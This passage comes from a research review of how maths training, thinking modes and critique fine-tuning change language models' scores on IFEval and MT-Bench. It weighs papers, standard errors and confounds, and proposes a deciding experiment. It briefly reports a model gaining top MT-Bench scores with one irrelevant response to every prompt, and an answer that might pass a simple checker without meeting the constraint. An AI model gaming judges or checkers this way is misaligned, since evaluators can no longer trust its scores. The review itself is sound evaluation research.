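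He sorted the instructions into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the groups were bound to differ on those models. He did not use results from four Hunyuan models from Tencent in the sorting, so they are the real test. On these models, thinking raised the pass rate on planning constraints by 11 to 20 points and lowered it on precision constraints by 5 to 10.

Answer length accounts for much of the harm. Thinking made some final answers longer, and a longer answer has more chances to include a forbidden comma. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers within 20% of each other in length, the loss on precision constraints shrank from 8.5 points to 1.8. This comparison leaves out the cases where thinking changed length most, so it may understate the harm.

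The models' reasoning gives mixed support to the idea that they lose track of the constraint. A search-engine model scored how closely each passage of reasoning matched the constraint. About half the time, the best match came in the first third of the reasoning, leaving a long stretch in which the model could lose track of the constraint. But for planning constraints, the match was closest in the 39 cases where thinking turned a success into a failure, so the model had considered the rule and still broke it.

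He also copied internal activations from successful runs into failed ones while the model was reading the prompt. When thinking had caused the model to break a precision constraint, at least one of the many copies he tried fixed the failure in 52% of cases. When the model had broken a planning constraint without thinking, the figure was 31%, which suggests that some of the benefit of thinking there comes from the written reasoning and cannot be supplied in advance. However, the prompts for the successful and failed runs differ only in the signal that turns thinking on or off, so a copy may work partly by changing that signal.

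### Forgetting, format drift and lost constraints

Maths training can lower an IFEval score in three ways. The model may lose the ability to carry out an instruction. Its output may change form, so that it runs too long, stops too soon or mixes reasoning with the answer. Or the model may keep the ability and the form but fail to apply the instruction's constraint because it gets lost during a long chain of thought.

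In an example from Huan and colleagues, the prompt asks for a resignation email and tells the model to repeat the request word for word before writing anything else. The model trained with SFT began "Okay, so I need to write an email", which already broke the rule. It then restated the rule correctly, kept discussing it for more than 3,000 tokens, and never wrote the email. Its habit of reasoning aloud caused the failure, since the correct restatement shows that it still understood the instruction and had not lost track of it. The RL-trained model repeated the request and wrote the email, but left out the double brackets required around the title. The only bracketed title in its response is in the repeated request, which might be enough to satisfy a simple checker.

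Qwen3-14B's recovery also counts against forgetting as the main cause of the early dip, since more maths training would be unlikely to restore a lost skill. Forgetting is a more plausible explanation for Granite's lasting loss and for the damage from NuminaMath, whose solutions contain no long reasoning in which a model could lose track of a constraint. But the NuminaMath damage could also come from a drift towards terse solutions, since training on short factual answers weakened instruction following in the experiments by Shi and colleagues.

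Measures of how far a model drifts from its starting point do not distinguish forgetting from a change of format. On IFEval prompts, Huan and colleagues found a KL divergence from the starting model of 0.283 after SFT with thinking off and 0.019 after RL. This fits the link between divergence and forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues described, but a model that only opens every answer in a new way also diverges from its starting point.

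The effects vary widely in size. For the official Qwen3-14B, whether the scored text included the reasoning probably accounts for most of a 39-point difference between two studies. With the reasoning removed, turning on thinking lowered the Qwen3 models' scores by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Repeating the constraint raised Qwen3-32B's score by 15 points on MathIF, where the model must also solve a hard problem. None of these studies measured all three causes on one model. That would require scoring a maths-trained model with its reasoning removed, scoring it again with the constraint repeated before the answer, and treating any remaining loss as possible forgetting.

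### Training on the constraints themselves

RL can reward a model for meeting checkable constraints, though Pyatkin and colleagues found that this can lower the quality of its answers. It also fails when the model never receives the reward. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to obey instructions about its reasoning, such as to reason in Chinese, in capital letters or in JSON format. Before training, it complied in 13% of cases. GRPO with a reward for compliance raised this to 64%, but compliance with the JSON instruction stayed at zero in every run. The model had not produced valid JSON reasoning before training either, so GRPO probably had no successes to reinforce.

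Their alternative corrects the model's own text in as few places as possible. The model starts to answer, and an editor (a simple program or GPT-5, depending on the instruction) finds the first point where the reasoning breaks the instruction. The editor replaces a short stretch there, on average fewer than two tokens, and the model continues from the corrected text. This repeats if the model breaks the instruction again. If the instruction is to reason in Chinese, inserting a few Chinese characters at the start may be enough to make the model write the rest in Chinese.

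Training then applies the NLL loss only to the replaced tokens. A KL penalty keeps the rest of the text close to what the original model would write. In the offline version, the edits come from a fixed set of responses. In the online version, the editor corrects new responses as the model changes. The last column shows IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad problems that the models answered without any instruction about their reasoning.

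| Training of Qwen3-32B | Compliance, trained instructions | Compliance, new instructions | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| SFT on GPT-5's responses | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| SFT on the edited responses | 40 | 5 | 61 |
| GRPO with compliance reward | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Edits only, offline | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Edits only, online | 97 | 34 | 59 |

Training the model to imitate GPT-5 led to good compliance but lowered its maths score by 18 points, another case of harm from training on text unlike the model's own. The most useful comparison is between SFT on the edited responses and the offline method, because both use the same text. Restricting the loss to the edited tokens more than doubled compliance. Even without the KL penalty, the offline method did better than SFT.

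A likely reason is that the corrections are a tiny part of each response. In a 2,000-token response with three two-token edits, the edits make up 0.3% of the text, so ordinary SFT computes most of its loss on tokens the model generated itself. DFT could make this worse, because the model generated something else at each of these points and would often have given the corrected token a low probability.

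The online version did best on the instructions it trained on and much worse on new ones, such as organising the reasoning into labelled sections. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that its later edits concentrate on the few remaining errors in the training instructions, whereas the offline edits cover the full range of the original model's mistakes.

They also applied the online method to IFEval, where they taught the model to write a draft, review it against the constraint, and revise it if the review found a violation. Each training prompt had a single constraint of one of three types: forbidden words, all capitals, or the number of words in capitals. The table shows the percentage of constraints met, averaged over types.

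| Constraint types | Constraints in prompt | Before training | After training | After training, told to use the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | one | 85 | 89 | 96 |
| Trained | several | 81 | 85 | 85 |
| New | one | 93 | 93 | 91 |
| New | several | 90 | 89 | 88 |

The only clear gain was 11 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 19) on single constraints of the trained types. The gain did not carry over to new types of constraint, where using the procedure may even have done slight harm. The weak step was the review, in which the model flagged and revised only 18% of the 631 first drafts that broke a constraint. Its revisions succeeded 62% of the time, so it repaired about one faulty draft in nine. CFT-trained models had the same weakness when they checked their own maths solutions.

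## Critique-trained models on IFEval and MT-Bench

Two papers measured how critique fine-tuning (CFT) affects instruction following. Wang and colleagues report gains on IFEval and MT-Bench, while Kapusuzoglu and colleagues report a loss of 21.3 points on IFEval. The starting models can explain much of this conflict, since the model that improved could barely follow instructions before CFT and the one that got worse already followed them well. It is less clear whether the critiques themselves cause the loss.

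### The two results

Wang and colleagues tested the versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from their WebInstruct experiments. The IFEval scores are percentages of individual instructions.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 29.1 | 4.79 |
| SFT, original answers | 31.5 | 33.0 | 5.23 |
| SFT, verified answers | 32.8 | 34.1 | 5.41 |
| SFT, GPT-4o's answers | 32.5 | 34.3 | 5.38 |
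| Developer's instruction tuning | 33.3 | 34.5 | 5.49 |
| CFT | 33.5 | 36.2 | 6.49 |

They conclude that CFT gives a model strong instruction following without imitation-based training.

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table includes IFEval, BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and HumanEval (coding). They did not use MT-Bench.

| Training of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | IFEval | BIG-Bench Hard | MuSR | HumanEval |
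|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 48.3 | 37.8 | 59.7 |
| SFT, original answers | 76.6 | 48.0 | 36.9 | 57.8 |
| SFT, teacher's answers | 77.5 | 47.0 | 39.0 | 58.7 |
| CFT, GPT-4o's critiques | 55.6 | 44.2 | 35.0 | 60.3 |
| Critique-guided distillation (CGD) | 76.1 | 47.1 | 39.3 | 64.6 |

The CFT model's score fell far more on IFEval than on any other test. A general collapse in ability would not explain this, because the model could still write working programs and its average on three science and reasoning tests rose from 29.9 to 36.4.

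### Which IFEval differences are real

IFEval contains about 834 instructions. For a model that follows 33% of them, the standard error is √(0.33 × 0.67 / 834), or 1.6 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such scores is 2.3 points. CFT's strict score is 0.7 points (about six instructions) above the best SFT score and 0.2 points (about two instructions) above the developer's model, so neither lead is evidence that CFT is better.

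This calculation treats the scores as independent, although the models answered the same prompts. If the CFT and SFT models got different results on 10% of the instructions, or 83 of them, the standard error of the difference would be √83 instructions, or 1.1 points, which is still larger than CFT's lead. More disagreement would increase the error. On loose scoring, CFT leads the best SFT model by 1.9 points, which is suggestive at most. None of these errors includes variation between training runs, and Wang and colleagues give only one score for each model.

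CFT's gain of 6.9 points over the base model is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. But SFT on the original answers, about half of which were wrong, also gained 4.9 points. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt (2024) found that even very narrow training can improve instruction following. Pretrained models fine-tuned only on poetry could respond to other requests, such as one for a recipe. Training on responses alone, without instructions, also worked. CFT's gain over the base model therefore does not show that critiques teach instruction following.

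The loss on LLaMA is much too large to be sampling error. It is about nine standard errors if responses were scored by instruction and more than seven if they were scored by whole prompt (Kapusuzoglu and colleagues do not specify which). Their other three methods stayed within a point of the starting score, so these results are not enough to rank CGD against ordinary SFT on IFEval.

### The gap on MT-Bench

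On MT-Bench, CFT scores 1.08 points higher than the best SFT model and 1.00 higher than the developer's model. Both gaps are close to the smallest difference that Anand estimated the test can detect with 80 questions and one judge.

The choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gap by itself. If the difference between two models' scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, its average over 80 questions has a standard error of 0.28. The gap of 1.08 points is nearly four times that. Anand's higher threshold also accounts for disagreement between judges, so a different judge might not prefer the CFT model.

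It is also unclear why CFT's answers scored higher. Better maths could have helped, since 30 of the 80 questions are about maths, reasoning or coding, but those questions would account for the whole gap only if CFT led by an average of 2.9 points on them. Wang and colleagues do not break the score down by category.

Length is another possible explanation for the MT-Bench gain. Critiques tend to be longer than answers, and judges tend to favour longer text. A model that explains more could therefore gain on MT-Bench without following more constraints, which is the pattern in these results. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on critiques about as long as the SFT answers, but they report only its maths scores. Testing that model on MT-Bench would be a simple way to check whether length explains the gain.

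The style of the training text can matter even when the text contains no requests. *Non-instructional Fine-tuning* (2024) trained models on passages that language models had written as continuations of other text. This raised the MT-Bench scores of both base and chat models, whereas fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on ordinary web text did not help. GPT-4o's prose might have had a similar effect in CFT, but SFT on GPT-4o's answers scored only 5.38, so its general style cannot be the full explanation. Those answers also ended with an "Answer:" line, which would look out of place in a travel blog post or roleplay, so the SFT model may have lost marks for adding one.

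A high score from a judge does not guarantee a relevant answer. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model achieved top scores on MT-Bench by giving the same irrelevant response to every prompt, and it uses IFEval partly for this reason. There is no sign that CFT models do anything similar, but IFEval shows almost no advantage for CFT over SFT, so the case that CFT improves instruction following depends on scores from a judge whose reasons nobody has examined.

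### How the starting model changes the result

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B followed 26.6% of the instructions and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct followed 76.9%. Even after its large drop, the LLaMA model scored 22 points higher than the CFT version of Qwen. The developer's instruction-tuned Qwen model is also a weak baseline because it specialises in mathematics. For comparison, a general 7B model in the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) averaged 48.5 over IFEval's four scores.

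The same effect could explain both LLaMA's drop and Qwen's gain. Suppose CFT makes any model break 34% of the instructions it used to follow and follow 22% of those it used to break. LLaMA would then fall from 76.9 to about 56, and Qwen would rise from 26.6 to about 34. The same calculation for SFT on the original WebInstruct answers gives much lower rates, 3% and 8% respectively.

These rates are chosen to fit the scores, so the fit is no evidence that they are right. If they are roughly correct, CFT changed Qwen's result on about a quarter of the instructions and SFT changed it on about 7%, even though the final scores are only two points apart. Comparing the models' results on each instruction would test this prediction.

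A low starting score can therefore hide damage, but it does not explain the damage on LLaMA, where SFT and CGD caused almost none. The two starting models also differ in family, specialisation and whether they had been instruction-tuned, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters.

### Is the critique objective to blame?

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause of the loss and suggest that it is inherent in training models to write critiques. But their comparison changes several things besides the training objective.

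In Kapusuzoglu and colleagues' IFEval test, the CFT model was trained on 50,000 critiques by GPT-4o, while the other methods used 100,000 examples. The teacher for CGD and for SFT on teacher answers was LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger model from the student's family. They also trained a CFT model on 100,000 critiques by that teacher, which would be the fairer comparison, but they give no IFEval score for it.

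The source of the text could matter a great deal. Lin and Han lowered the same LLaMA model's IFEval score by 11.5 points with ordinary SFT on Gemini's maths solutions. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary SFT lowered general abilities, including instruction following, by an average of 33.2 points. Large losses are therefore possible without critiques. But unfamiliar text does not always do harm. In this experiment, SFT on the original WebInstruct answers, which Qwen and Mixtral models had refined, lowered LLaMA's score by only 0.3 points.

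The paper lists a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for all methods. At that rate, SFT and CGD made twice as many updates as CFT without losing instruction following, so the rate alone cannot explain CFT's loss. CFT might still need a lower rate, since a fivefold increase hurt its maths scores much more than CGD's. The runs comparing learning rates did not include IFEval or any rate below 10⁻⁶, so the learning rate could still be part of the problem.

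The learning rate doesn't easily explain why the two papers disagree either. Wang and colleagues used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ but made only 98 updates, compared with about 780 for CFT on LLaMA. Multiplying the rate by the number of updates gives a rough measure of how far training can move a model, and this product was about 1.6 times as large for LLaMA.

A lower learning rate might protect IFEval scores only by making the model learn less. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared two learning rates and two lengths of training and found that, with SFT, better performance on the new task comes with more forgetting. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (2025), a model trained at a lower learning rate to label parts of speech still forgot a great deal and learned the task poorly, although some results suggested that better settings might exist.

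A chat template marks where the user's message ends and the model's response begins. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct had already learned to write ordinary answers in the response, where CFT trains it to write critiques. A base model has a weaker tendency to answer there, so CFT has less to override. If the prompt clearly signals when a critique is wanted, the model may be able to keep the two kinds of response separate, but neither paper compares templates.

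Hewitt's results give some reason to expect this separation even without a special signal, because models trained on a narrow subject did not carry its style over to very different instructions. If the same holds for CFT, a model should write critiques mainly in response to questions like those in its training data, and less often in response to an IFEval prompt for a letter or a poem. But Hewitt started from pretrained models, and an instruction-tuned model may behave differently.

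CFT data contain only critiques, so nothing in training preserves the model's usual way of answering. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding ordinary responses when training models as shopping and customer-service agents. A stronger model reviewed each step an agent took. After a mistake, the agent saw a message flagging the error, and the training target was a one-sentence critique followed by the correct action. After a correct step, the target was the agent's own action, with a tenth of the weight.

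On the customer-service tasks, this raised the success rate of Nemotron 3 Nano 4B from 47.8% to 60.3%. Without the ordinary correct steps, the rate was 53.2%. Zeng and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to training only on targets that follow a mistake, when most steps at test time are ordinary. But giving the correct steps half the weight instead of a tenth lowered the success rate by 5.6 points.

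The critique-only version kept the ordinary steps but removed the corrected actions from the training targets. It beat the version trained on corrections without critiques in all eight combinations of model and task, by an average of 5.0 points. The customer-service tasks also required some instruction following, because the agents had to obey a written company policy. Models can evidently learn to write critiques and still behave well on ordinary requests, at least when the data include ordinary responses and the prompt flags when a critique is due. The experiment did not include IFEval or MT-Bench, and it did not separate the effect of the flag from the effect of including ordinary responses.

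Ordinary responses may not be necessary if the critiques suit the model. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* used none, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and ten passes through the data. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still improved at maths when it trained on its own critiques, but not when it trained on WebInstruct's, which GPT-4o wrote. The model's own critiques used its usual long reasoning, so they were closer to ordinary responses than GPT-4o's were. This suggests that the form of the critiques is more likely to be the problem than the training objective is, though the tests covered only maths and science.

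### Signs of critique-like output

The direct evidence for format drift is two sample responses in Kapusuzoglu and colleagues' paper. One is the true-or-false answer described earlier, which ends with a critique's verdict and has no box. In the other, the CFT model correctly works out that multiplying by a certain matrix is an isomorphism (a reversible linear map), but its response also ends with a verdict and has no box. GPT-4o was instructed to end its critiques with this kind of verdict, so the CFT model learned it from the training text.

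They also point to a spike in the training loss at the start of CFT. Any unfamiliar text could cause such a spike, so the sample responses are the better evidence.

On IFEval, a stray verdict at the end of a response would break a required closing phrase, a JSON layout or a rule to write entirely in lowercase. It would not affect most keyword requirements or a minimum length. Loose scoring can remove the last line before checking, so a large gap between strict and loose scores would suggest that the model is adding such verdicts, but Kapusuzoglu and colleagues give only one score per model.

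Wang and colleagues report both strict and loose IFEval scores. The gap between them is 2.7 points, or about 23 instructions, for their CFT model, compared with 1.2 to 1.8 points for the other trained models. The CFT model may therefore be adding opening lines, closing lines or bold text that the instructions do not allow. However, the untrained model has a gap of 2.5 points, so it may already have been doing this before CFT.

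### An experiment that would decide it

Later papers on CFT have mostly measured other abilities. Wang, Nie and colleagues tested critiques of a single problem on maths and logic, and Light and colleagues used CFT as a baseline for coding agents. Resolving the conflict requires testing both a base model and its instruction-tuned version, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Huan and colleagues measured IFEval scores of 47.4 and 80.0 for these models, high enough for a drop to be detectable in either.

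Each model would train on four datasets built from the same 50,000 questions:

| Training target | What it tests |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answers | harm from the teacher's text |
| GPT-4o's critiques | harm from critique targets |
| GPT-4o's critiques, with a clear flag in the prompt | the role of the template |
| 90% critiques, 10% the starting model's own answers | the lack of ordinary responses |

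The datasets should have the same number of examples and similar numbers of target tokens. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, training on a full dataset gave better IFEval results than training on smaller, carefully selected subsets, so unequal amounts of data could distort the comparison. Each dataset also needs training runs at several learning rates, including some below 10⁻⁶.

One run would be enough to detect another 20-point loss, but detecting small differences requires several seeds. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two methods' five-run averages has a standard error of 0.95 points.

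If critique targets are the cause, the instruction-tuned model should lose IFEval points at every learning rate that improves its maths, and neither the flag nor mixing in ordinary answers should prevent the loss. If GPT-4o's text is the cause, the model trained on GPT-4o's answers should lose about as much. If the flag or the mixed data restores the IFEval score, CFT would need a better training recipe but not a new objective.

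The researchers should count how many responses contain a verdict or refer to a student's solution, then rescore IFEval with those lines removed. Any increase in the score would measure the effect of format drift. On MT-Bench, they should use judges from at least two model families, report scores for each category and compare answers of similar length. Some of this work requires no new training because the CFT version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is publicly available.
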